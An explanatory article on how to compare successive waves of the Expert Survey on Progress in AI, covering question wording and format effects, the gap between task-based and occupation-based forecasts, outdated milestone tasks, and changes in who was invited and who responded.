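# Comparing surveys of AI experts over time when the questions and the respondents change

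## What do the repeated surveys ask, and what is a difference between two waves made of?

Researchers have polled AI experts about the arrival of human-level AI since 1972, and fairly regularly since 2016. They ask when machines will be able to do the work that people do, and often also how good or bad that would be for humanity. The answers are evidence of what experts believe, not of whether they are right. Much of the interest is in whether experts now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to.

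The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs with academic collaborators. Results have been published for three rounds, or waves, of the survey. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of existing by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) presents the three dates together, and other writers have cited the change between 2022 and 2023 as a finding in its own right. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports it as a "13-year shift".

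Researchers may have shifted their forecasts by thirteen years. But the three dates show this only if comparable people answered comparable questions in each wave, the researchers who ignored the invitation differed from those who responded in much the same way each time, and the analysts used the same method to turn answers into a date. None of these conditions is safe to assume, and some are known to be false.

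### The three waves and their two questions

All three waves went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues.

| Wave | Dates | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | All 2015 authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 461 | 202 |
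| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | All 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 1,714 | 774 |

NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML are the big machine learning conferences. The 2023 wave added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Between 15% and 21% of the people contacted took part. The 2016 counts include answers that the analysts later threw out, so they are a little too high compared with the others. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that she ran a fourth wave in 2024 and that results are "coming soon".

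The last two columns of the table use two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is about jobs instead of tasks, and is reached when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and at lower cost than people. Under both definitions, respondents should consider what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and ignore work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

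In every wave, the FAOL forecast has come out more than sixty years later than the HLMI forecast, even though the two events sound nearly identical and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The well-known forecasts of 2061, 2060 and 2047 are for HLMI. The questions are also presented differently. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question comes after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher).

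The organisers put each timing question in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until the event reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that the event will have happened by each of three future dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years away. (Most other questions use 50 years for the longest. The 40 was a typo in 2016, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains, and the organisers kept it so that later waves would match.) Each respondent has an equal chance of getting either format and keeps it for the whole survey. Fixed-years questions produce later forecasts, although someone with a settled view of the future should give compatible answers in either format.

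### From three answers to one date

The field's forecast of 2047 is calculated from individual respondents' answers. It helps to follow one person's answers through the calculation.

Take an imaginary respondent in 2023 who expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Those happen to be the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data. Three points don't make a curve, so the analysts have to supply one. They use the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided humps that start at zero and trail off to the right. Its density at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), with a shape *k* and a scale *θ* to choose. Writing *F*(*t*) for the probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t*, the analysts look for the *k* and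 *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

[0.10 − *F*(5)]² + [0.50 − *F*(20)]² + [0.90 − *F*(50)]²

For this respondent, the best-fitting gamma distribution has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. Its curve passes within a percentage point of all three answers. It also gives HLMI a 24% chance within ten years. The respondent never gave that figure, which depends on both their answers and the choice of a gamma distribution.

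The analysts do this for everyone, in both formats, and then average all the curves at each future year. If one person's curve is at 50% in 2043 and another's is at 10%, the average for 2043 is 30%. The averaged curve is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%. That date is neither the median respondent's answer nor the mean of everyone's dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) set up this procedure for the 2016 wave, and the later waves kept its main steps.

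### Who is in the series

A survey has a target population, the people whose views the organisers want to know, and a sample, the people they approach. ESPAI's target population is people who published at certain venues in the year before the survey, a narrower group than "AI experts". Only some of the people approached reply.

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning each wave draws a fresh sample. Panels, which survey the same people again, are rare in this field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people from ESPAI's 2016 wave and yielded matched answers from 49 of them.

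The distinction matters especially here because the field has grown fast. In 2016 the organisers contacted 1,634 authors from the two conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that they contacted about 4,271 in 2022, which was only half of the pool. The reachable population had therefore grown roughly fivefold, and most of the people in it in 2022 can't have been in it six years earlier. If the newcomers had arrived with shorter timelines than the existing researchers, AI researchers as a group would expect HLMI sooner than before, even if no individual had changed their mind. A repeated cross-section can show the change in the group, but showing that individuals changed their minds requires a panel, or at least a comparison within groups that stay much the same.

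### What a difference consists of

When two waves give different dates, the gap between them is a sum:

*observed difference = change of belief + wording effect + composition effect + change in nonresponse bias + processing effect + sampling error*

The change of belief is the part of the difference that people want to measure. It is how far the predicted date would have moved if the same mix of people had been asked the same questions both times, all of them had replied, and the analysts had calculated the results the same way.

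A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by a change in the definition, the format or the questions that come before. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, changed the definition of HLMI in 2019, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own. The gap between ESPAI's two formats is large, but each wave splits its respondents evenly between them. As long as the gap stays the same size, it shifts every wave's date in the same direction by about the same amount, so it adds little to the difference between waves.

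A composition effect is a difference between waves caused by a change in the mix of respondents. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. A larger share of Asian graduates in a later wave would make the overall forecast earlier even if nobody in either group had changed their mind.

Nonresponse bias arises when the people who reply hold different views from the people who don't. Only a change in this bias contributes to the difference between two waves, because a bias of the same size in both cancels out. A survey with a constant bias can therefore measure the change in opinion correctly even if its estimates of the level are badly off.

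The processing effect comes from differences between waves in how analysts turn raw answers into a published date, including which answers they discard, which curve they fit and how they average. Even rounding can matter. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 36.6 years, or 2059, and the later paper gives 2060 for the same wave. One year is a small difference in a forecast of this kind, but it is as large as the whole reported change between 2016 and 2022.

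Finally, part of the difference between two waves is sampling error. Surveying a different random half of the 2021 authors would have produced a slightly different date, and so would a different random allocation of questions, because no one in ESPAI answers all of them.

The difference between two headline dates combines six unknown terms, so the dates alone are not enough to work out the size of each. The terms can also have opposite signs, so a near-zero difference, such as 2061 to 2060, could mean that nothing changed or that other terms offset a real shift toward earlier dates.

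Sampling error is the only one of the six terms that a larger sample reduces. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so going from 461 answers on HLMI in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023 cut it by almost half. If a new phrase in the question adds ten years to the answers, that shift would remain even if the survey reached every AI researcher. Adamczewski points out that the shaded confidence band around the published curves measures only the uncertainty from a finite sample and is far narrower than the spread of individual opinion. The band also doesn't account for changes in wording or in who replied.

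AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that it "can accurately report changes over time" because the questions have stayed almost entirely identical. Identical questions keep the wording effect small, as long as respondents still understand the words the same way. They don't address nonresponse, processing or the composition effect. Between 2022 and 2023, for example, the organisers went from two venues to six, though they checked and found that authors from the new venues held similar views to the rest. To support its claim, AI Impacts needs that kind of evidence for each of the other terms.

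### Calendar dates and years ahead

Even without any error, the same answers can show different changes between waves, depending on whether forecasts are expressed as calendar dates or as lengths of time from the survey date.

Between the 2016 and 2022 waves, the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the number of years ahead fell from 45 to about 38. AI Impacts, working with its unrounded figure, described the timeline at the time as "about eight years shorter". Both descriptions are correct, but six of those years had passed between the waves, so a respondent who forecast 2061 both times would have shown the same six-year drop. Only the remaining year or two can reflect a revision of any kind.

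The calendar date is the better measure of whether opinion has moved. Years ahead measures how much time researchers think is left, which matters to someone planning a career or a regulation. It also makes it easy to spot a forecast that never gets any closer. If researchers said "45 years" in every wave, their expected date would move a year later every year. The choice of measure hardly matters between 2022 and 2023, because the distance fell by fourteen years, from 38 to 24, and only one of those years is due to the passage of time.

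Someone who learns nothing except that HLMI hasn't arrived yet should move their 50% date slightly later. Suppose the imaginary respondent of 2023, whose 50% date was 2043, reaches 2028 without HLMI or any other relevant news. They now have to spread the probability they had given to the years before 2028 over the years that remain, which moves their 50% date to about 2045. A date that stays the same over several years therefore reflects a small shift toward expecting HLMI sooner.

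The questions all count years from the date of the survey. A respondent who gave the probability of HLMI "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first wave and by about 2043 in the third. This is one reason why, as Adamczewski notes, nobody can compare the raw fixed-years percentages from different waves date for date. Someone has to fit a curve to each wave's answers and read off the same calendar year from each, so even the simplest comparison over time depends on this processing.

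## How far do answers move when only the wording changes?

The wording effect is the easiest to measure of the six terms in the difference between two waves, because the organisers can measure it within a single wave. They write two versions of a question and assign them to respondents at random. With several hundred people in each group, the groups should hold nearly the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions. ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to one of two formats, which amounts to such an experiment on every timing question.

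### Naming dates or naming probabilities

The two halves of the 2023 wave gave very different forecasts for HLMI. When Grace and colleagues combined each half's answers separately, respondents who named dates for given probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, 17 years ahead, while those who named probabilities for given years put it at 2057, 34 years ahead. The headline date of 2047 blends the two halves in equal shares. If 60% of the answers had come from respondents who named probabilities, the blended date would have been a year or two later.

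The difference appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not cause it. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, so about half of this group thought it at least as likely as not by then. If the fixed-years half held the same views, their median probability for 20 years ahead should also have been 50%. In the figures Adamczewski tabulates, it was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

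The earlier waves show the same pattern. AI Impacts reported that in 2016, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years ahead, but those asked for the probability 40 years ahead gave a median of 30%. For 2022, Grace (2022) gives preliminary combined forecasts of 29 years for the half given fixed probabilities and 46 years for the half given fixed years.

The effect extends beyond HLMI. In 2016, the fixed-years format produced later forecasts for every job on the list. In Adamczewski's breakdown of the 2023 answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the other half, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

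Psychologists had found similar differences before, but Grace and colleagues note in their paper on the 2016 wave that the psychological research gives no clear guidance on which format produces better forecasts, so they average the two. That is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it leaves open what the average is an estimate of. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable".

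### Every task or every job

Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI changes the forecast much more than changing the format does. In 2023 the combined forecasts put HLMI 24 years away and FAOL 93, and the gap was larger in the two earlier waves.

The order of the two forecasts is as odd as the gap between them. HLMI covers every task, including things nobody does for a living, and a whole job can count as one complicated task, so HLMI should, if anything, come after FAOL. Respondents expected it much earlier. In the 2016 fixed-years format, they gave a median probability of 10% to HLMI within 20 years and 0.01% to FAOL.

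Respondents were assigned one question or the other at random, so the questionnaire caused the gap. But the two versions differ in more than the definition, so the whole gap can't be attributed to swapping "tasks" for "occupations".

One difference is that only the HLMI respondents read a preamble asking them to assume that science continues undisrupted. The preamble appears in both AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and its 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022). Without it, people who give some probability to a war or a collapse in research funding would give later dates.

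The other is the questions about particular jobs that come before FAOL. Respondents estimate when four named jobs will be automated, then think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. They have therefore just pictured the hardest job to automate that they can think of, which the HLMI respondents have not.

In the essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee considers possible explanations for the gap and finds none fully satisfying. The preamble would explain it only if most respondents had read the wording more closely than the author thinks they did. "Full automation of labor" may have made people think of adoption, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. The author's best guess is that the word "task" caused the gap. Respondents may have taken it to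 mean something narrow and well specified, perhaps purely mental, whereas a job includes physical work and many vague responsibilities. If so, some of the gap comes from respondents giving different answers to what they rightly saw as different questions, rather than from a wording effect.

The answers about single jobs help a little in choosing between these explanations. In 2016 the median date for a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years away, ten years later than the median date for HLMI. Together, the two medians imply that machines would do every task better than people a decade before they could do AI research, though no individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions. The late dates appear before respondents reach the phrase "full automation of labor", so that phrase can't be the whole explanation. A missing preamble, a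 narrow reading of "task", or the effect of dwelling on particular jobs would each fit the pattern.

The organisers could separate these effects by putting the job questions before the HLMI question for some respondents, or by dropping the preamble for a random half. The essay suggests a simpler approach of asking some people both questions and seeing whether they notice the difference. For now, the 70-year gap measures the combined effect of these changes.

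Readers of the research literature rarely learn that the HLMI and FAOL dates differ. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for human-level AI. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also mentioned FAOL.

### A factor of 750,000, and a change that did nothing

Wording affects estimates of very small probabilities even more. Karger and colleagues (2023), at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked college graduates in two ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Some answered with a percentage, and their median was 5%. Others filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

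The two versions differ in both the response format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered, and either could have. A percentage box encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 in 100. The lightning example draws people toward odds in the millions.

AI researchers may be harder to sway. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity in a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expects it to be smaller among experts, most of whom had already formed a view. Grace and colleagues also think that quantitative training may make researchers less susceptible. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, although one might expect practice with small probabilities to lower it. These arguments are sensible, but running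 the experiment on researchers would provide better evidence.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) criticises a scenario question in the institute's expert panel and cites the experiment as proof that presentation can change answers enormously. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers behind the panel, replies that the experiment shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities, which is different from the effect of phrasing. Murphy has a point, because nobody should expect rewording a question about timelines to change answers by a factor of 750,000. But switching from percentages to odds would still spoil a comparison between two surveys, whatever the effect is called. ESPAI has always used percentages, and its own variants of the extinction question produce medians of 5% or 10%.

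Some wording changes have no detectable effect on answers. ESPAI asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research and lists examples, such as making machine learning easier for people to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. In 2023 the organisers wanted to add an example about finding and reducing bias in AI models, so they gave half of the respondents the old list and the other half the longer one.

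The two groups' answers were almost identical, differing by 0.03 standard deviations (*t* = −0.58, *p* = .564). A difference would have been easy to predict, because the new example brings in fairness, which many researchers care about even if they have no interest in existential risk.

An effect large enough to matter when reading the trend is unlikely, because 1,329 people answered, which puts the 95% margin of error at about 0.11 standard deviations either way. A high *p*-value alone would not show this, since a sample too small to detect an effect could also produce one. Grace and colleagues pooled the two versions. Earlier waves had used the old list, so the split also links the new wording to the old series.

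Whether people filled in a year or a percentage affected their answers more than adding a fifth example to the list did, though the reverse would have seemed more likely. Perhaps a fifth example adds little once four have made the meaning clear, but that explanation is easy to give after seeing the results.

### When does a constant bias cancel?

If the effect of a wording change is so hard to predict, the cautious policy is to keep the original wording, even when it is wrong. The ESPAI organisers have done this in the fixed-years question on HLMI, where they kept a figure of 40 years that should have been 50.

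Correcting the error might change the fitted curve, because the format experiment shows that respondents don't have settled forecasts that would produce much the same curve whatever dates they were asked about. They may well treat the last date offered as "the far future", in which case moving it by ten years would change the curve's shape. But if the error is kept, the last HLMI answer is for a different date from the last answer on FAOL or on any single job.

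The paper on the 2016 wave describes the fixed-years questions as covering 10, 25 and 50 years, which doesn't match the HLMI question that respondents saw. To check whether two questions match, it is better to compare the questionnaires than the published descriptions of them.

The policy relies on a constant bias cancelling out when waves are compared. Whether it does depends on what "constant" means.

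Suppose an ideally worded question would produce a forecast *T*₁ years ahead in the first wave and *T*₂ in the second. If the actual wording adds *b* years to both forecasts, the bias cancels and the difference is still *T*₁ − *T*₂. If the wording multiplies both forecasts by *m*, the difference becomes *m*(*T*₁ − *T*₂). With *m* = 2, a fall from 20 years ahead to 10 becomes a fall from 40 to 20, so the measured shift is 20 years instead of 10. The proportional change is still correct, because the forecast halves in both cases.

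A bias that multiplies forecasts can reverse the direction in which the expected date moves. If the ideal question would produce a forecast of 20 years in 2016 and 15 years in 2022, the expected date would move one year later, from 2036 to 2037. If the wording doubled both forecasts, the date would appear to move four years earlier, from 2056 to 2052.

ESPAI's own gaps give some idea of which model is closer. The table gives the number of years until each combined forecast reaches 50%.

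| Versions compared | Wave | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities and fixed-years (HLMI) | 2022 | 29 | 46 | 17 | 1.6 |
| Fixed-probabilities and fixed-years (HLMI) | 2023 | 17 | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 2016 | 45 | 122 | 77 | 2.7 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 2022 | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 2023 | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |

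The adding model fits the two formats better, since the gap between them stayed at 17 years while the ratio rose. The 2016 survey also provides some support. The paper on that wave plots the two curves without giving their dates, but it includes a regression in which fixed-probabilities answers were about 29% shorter, a ratio of 1.4. A fixed gap would produce this pattern, with the ratio rising as the forecasts get nearer. The regression is imprecise, though, and its margin of error runs from almost no difference to a nearly twofold one.

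It isn't settled whether the question format adds a fixed delay to timelines or multiplies them. The figure of 46 years for 2022 lies beyond the last date in the question, so it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. One detail in the raw answers also favours multiplication. In 2016, the fixed-years half gave a 30% probability for the date that the other half had put at 50%. In 2023, the fixed-years half again gave 30%, although that date was now 20 years ahead instead of 40. This is what we would expect if the format stretched everyone's timeline by the same factor. A fixed delay of many years should have affected the shorter timeline more and lowered the 30%.

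The comparison between 2022 and 2023 doesn't depend on settling this. The two formats give different forecasts for when HLMI will arrive, but both forecasts fell by 12 years, one from 29 to 17 and the other from 46 to 34.

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. The remaining time shrank by about a third in both cases, 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL. The multiplying model, in which both remaining times shrink by the same proportion, therefore fits these changes well, while the adding model, in which both dates move by the same number of years, fits them badly.

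Neither model works between 2016 and 2022. The wording of both questions stayed the same, but the forecast distance to HLMI fell by seven years while the distance to FAOL rose by twenty. Much of that may be noise. Few people answered the FAOL question in those waves, and no fixed-years respondent gave a probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, so forecasts past a century depend heavily on the fitted curve. Still, on the evidence of those two waves, whether researchers came to expect human-level AI earlier or later depends on which question one uses.

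## Does a question repeated word for word still ask the same thing?

The standard remedy for a changed questionnaire is to compare only matched questions, which are worded identically in both waves. Any bias in the wording should then largely cancel out. ESPAI has many questions to compare, because besides HLMI and FAOL it covers a long list of narrow tasks, or milestones, including folding laundry, transcribing speech, writing a bestseller and winning the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.

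The 2016 questionnaire listed 32 of these tasks, and all of them appeared in the later waves. A task counts as feasible if one of the "best resourced labs" could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent forecasts only a few tasks, in one of the two usual formats, and the analysts combine the answers as they do for HLMI.

### Earlier than in 2022, later than in 2016

Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because more than a year passed between the two surveys, the average time from survey to forecast date fell by at least two years.

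The count is weak evidence, because 32 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine. The average shift is stronger evidence. The shifts had a standard deviation of 2.0 years, which for 32 independent tasks implies a standard error of about 0.35 years (the paper gives 0.18). Grace and colleagues also tested each task separately, using the years-ahead answers from the fixed-probabilities half. Seven shifts were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two, and all seven were towards earlier dates. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved most, to about six years sooner. The forecast for proving publishable theorems hardly moved, though its margin of error was seven years either way.

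The one-year shift for these tasks can't be compared directly with the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, because respondents placed nearly all of the tasks within a decade, and a task expected in eight years can't move 13 years closer.

By contrast, the predicted dates for 3 of 18 tasks moved earlier than in 2016, and 15 moved later. Taken at face value, this means researchers came to expect narrow tasks to take longer, even as their predicted date for HLMI moved earlier.

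Grace and colleagues describe the 18 tasks in the comparison as those "asked in 2016", but the 2016 questionnaire had 32, and the same paper says that the later waves included all of them. The 18 probably come from a chart in their paper on the 2016 wave, which showed exactly 18 milestones, chosen because a short label could describe them accurately. Neither paper confirms this. If it is right, 14 tasks were left out of the comparison because their names were too long for a chart label, even though the supplement to the 2016 paper gives forecasts for all 32.

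Much of the 15-to-3 split would have happened anyway. Forecast dates must be in the future, so once a task's old date has passed, its new date can only be later. In 2016, respondents put winning at Angry Birds three years away, winning the World Series of Poker less than four, and folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players about six. All four dates had passed by the 2023 wave. For seven more of the 18 tasks, the dates forecast in 2016 fell within about two years after the 2023 wave, so they could hardly move earlier.

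The three tasks whose forecasts did move earlier were almost certainly the three that had been expected latest. In 2016 the forecasts were 2049 for the bestseller, about 2050 for the Putnam and 2059 for publishable theorems. By 2023 respondents expected the first two within ten years and the theorems in 2045.

This doesn't explain everything. The forecast dates for three of the four occupations in ESPAI were also later than in 2016. One was surgeon, which the 2016 respondents had put at 2053, so there was plenty of room for it to move earlier.

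### Old words in a new year

A question's wording can stay the same while the things it refers to change. The theorem task is about proofs publishable in top journals "today", which meant 2016 in the first wave and 2023 in the third. The "best resourced labs" of 2023 had far more money and computing power than those of 2016, so more tasks would have been feasible for them even if nobody had learned anything new. The high-school history essay has to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these checked for copied text, but by 2023 some also checked for text written by AI, and passing that check has little to do with how well a machine writes about history.

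Several tasks also come with notes on the state of research, which are now out of date. In the 2016 questionnaire, as AI Impacts reproduces it, the task of recognising an object after seeing it once includes the remark that "currently, deep networks often need hundreds of examples". The LEGO task cites a 2016 system that could join single large pieces. These notes gave respondents in 2016 a useful sense of how far the field had to go, but respondents in 2023 read the same notes. They might have taken the LEGO note as a sign that nothing better had been built and given a later date, or they might have skipped it. The published experiments on wording don't cover the notes, so the size of any effect is unknown.

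The organisers did update a few of the task descriptions. In the preprint on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues mention "minor edits to task descriptions" between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, respondents read that some Atari games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, an early kind of game-playing AI. In the later version, those games "initially posed problems". The organisers kept the word "currently" in the object-recognition task. Edits this small are probably harmless, but they show that after seven years the organisers sometimes can't keep a sentence both identical and true.

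### Forecasting what has already happened

In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game played in the main event of the World Series of Poker. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 still gave the poker task a date in the future. The organisers had kept every old task "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". The question is "how many years until" the task is feasible, with no box for "already", so respondents could only give that answer by entering zero, and evidently many didn't.

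To score the 2016 forecasts, Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to work out how many of the 32 tasks AI had achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition of "feasible" includes a year for a lab to do the work, he compared that count with the number of tasks respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and estimated from the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format that the experts had expected about 9.

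He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to come sooner by the same factor, they would have scored worse than 0.25.

That is respectable, but a forecaster who knew in advance that the total would be 10 out of 32, and so gave every task a 31% chance, would have scored about 0.215, almost as well. So most of the experts' accuracy came from getting the overall pace right. The experts did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since Levermore got a much worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks.

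Levermore's uncertainty is the more useful figure for anyone comparing waves. His 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved runs from 7 to 15, or from about a fifth of the list to nearly half, even though he had the exact wording and could look up the evidence.

Much of the trouble comes from the wording. In the Python task, a system has to write a sorting algorithm when given "only" a specification and some examples. Models that write code have seen countless sorting algorithms in training. Levermore counted the task as achieved, but someone who treats training data as part of what the system was given would not. He counted Angry Birds as not achieved because he was looking for public demonstrations. But the definition of "feasible" covers what a lab could do if it chose to, and the best-funded labs have little reason to work on Angry Birds.

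Respondents face the same ambiguities with much less time to think about them, so the date they give for one of these tasks partly reflects how strictly they read the task, and may also reflect how closely they follow the news. Of the seven clear shifts between 2022 and 2023, four were for tasks that Levermore had already counted as achieved before the 2023 wave: transcribing speech, recreating a scene on video from a new angle, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Researchers probably did change their minds about these tasks, but they may have revised their view of what AI could already do, whereas people who cite the series usually want to know what researchers expect in the future.

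### A list that wears out

Dropping the achieved tasks would create a worse problem. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of ten tasks a 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2022. By then AI has achieved five of them, as expected, and the organisers remove those from the questionnaire. Forecasters now have to give the other five later dates, because the old date has passed. Comparing the matched tasks would show all five moving later, which looks like growing pessimism, even though the original forecasts were sound and nobody has reason to be more pessimistic. With each wave, the remaining list would also contain a larger share of very hard tasks and of tasks too vague for anyone to tell whether AI has done them.

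ESPAI avoids this by keeping all its old tasks, but respondents now expect far fewer of them to be a long way off. In 2016 respondents put 12 of the 32 tasks more than ten years away. In 2023 they still put only two of them that far away: proving publishable theorems, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world by experimenting in it.

The organisers added seven harder or more current tasks in 2023, including wiring a new house and writing a machine learning paper. Respondents put four of the seven more than ten years away, so most of the list's long-range forecasts are now for new tasks and can't be compared with earlier surveys.

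One of the new tasks shows how quickly fixed wording can cause difficulties. The system receives a list of famous open problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents in 2023 expected this in 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks and three years after the same wave's date for machines that can do every task.

AI-assisted work solved two of the Millennium problems in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed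 it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The Riemann hypothesis is a long-standing problem of the right kind, and it is now solved, but the condition about human input is harder to satisfy. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account of how he steered the work, first through an easier version of the problem and then towards a version in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because this was a collaboration, the proof doesn't count on a strict reading. OpenAI's solution would count only if nobody steered the system after giving it the problem.

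But the task only has to be feasible. If a mathematician and a model can prove the Riemann hypothesis together, a leading lab could plausibly get a model to solve some problem on the list alone within a year. In the next wave, two respondents with the same beliefs about AI could sensibly answer "zero years" and "five years" because they read the question differently.

The list of unsolved problems has also changed. In 2023 it included the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. Respondents who see the same words in a future wave will be forecasting only the problems that AI had not yet solved, which may well be harder. They could give a later date for that reason alone.

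### The rest of the questionnaire, and the people answering it

When the forecast date moves between two waves of a matched question, a deliberate change to the definition or format can't be the cause. That is a good reason to prefer matched questions, because either change can shift a forecast by decades. But the surrounding questions may also affect the answers, and they can change even when the matched question doesn't. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to "the order and flow of the questions" among the differences from 2022. The 2023 survey also added tasks, so someone could be asked about folding laundry and a Millennium Prize problem in the same sitting, which might make the laundry seem closer than it otherwise would.

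The respondents were different too. In 2016 each task had between 24 and 52 respondents, and in 2023 each had around 250, from a wider set of venues.

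## How much depends on which researchers are asked and which reply?

A matched question can produce different dates in two waves because different people answered it. The organisers of ESPAI may invite different researchers, and the mix of those who reply may also change. Changes in the invitations are fairly easy to check because the organisers publish how they chose whom to invite, but it is harder to tell how the mix of respondents changed, since about five in six of the people they contacted in the two later waves never answered a question.

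### Invitations, payment and dropouts

The 2016 and 2022 waves both surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the organisers shared the list of authors with another research team, and the two teams divided it at random, so ESPAI contacted only half of the 2021 authors. The only drawback of the split is a little extra sampling error.

Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 wave to every author they could reach at six venues. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 messages failed to arrive. That left 18,459 people, or about 85% of the authors.

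| Wave | People contacted | Replied | Finished, of those who replied | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | Not given | A "financial reward" of unstated size |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 17% | 73% | None mentioned |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 15% | 95% | $50, or a donation to charity |

The response rate seems to have fallen with each survey, but the trend depends on what counts as a reply. The 2022 and 2023 rates both include partial replies, and in 2023 answering one question was enough to be counted. Among those contacted, the share who finished the survey rose from about 12.5% in 2022 to 14.4% in 2023.

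Dropouts are a bigger problem for comparing views of risk between 2022 and 2023 than for comparing forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL. The questions on HLMI and FAOL come first in the 2022 questionnaire, as AI Impacts published it. In both years, about 90% of respondents gave a usable answer to one or the other. The question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity comes later. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents (76%) answered it, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 (97%) in 2023.

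Payment changed too. AI Impacts mentions no payment in its account of the 2022 survey. In 2023 it tested the effect of payment by putting the email addresses in random order and offering the first 1,003 people $50 and the next 1,003 nothing. The response rate was "substantially higher" in the group offered payment, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

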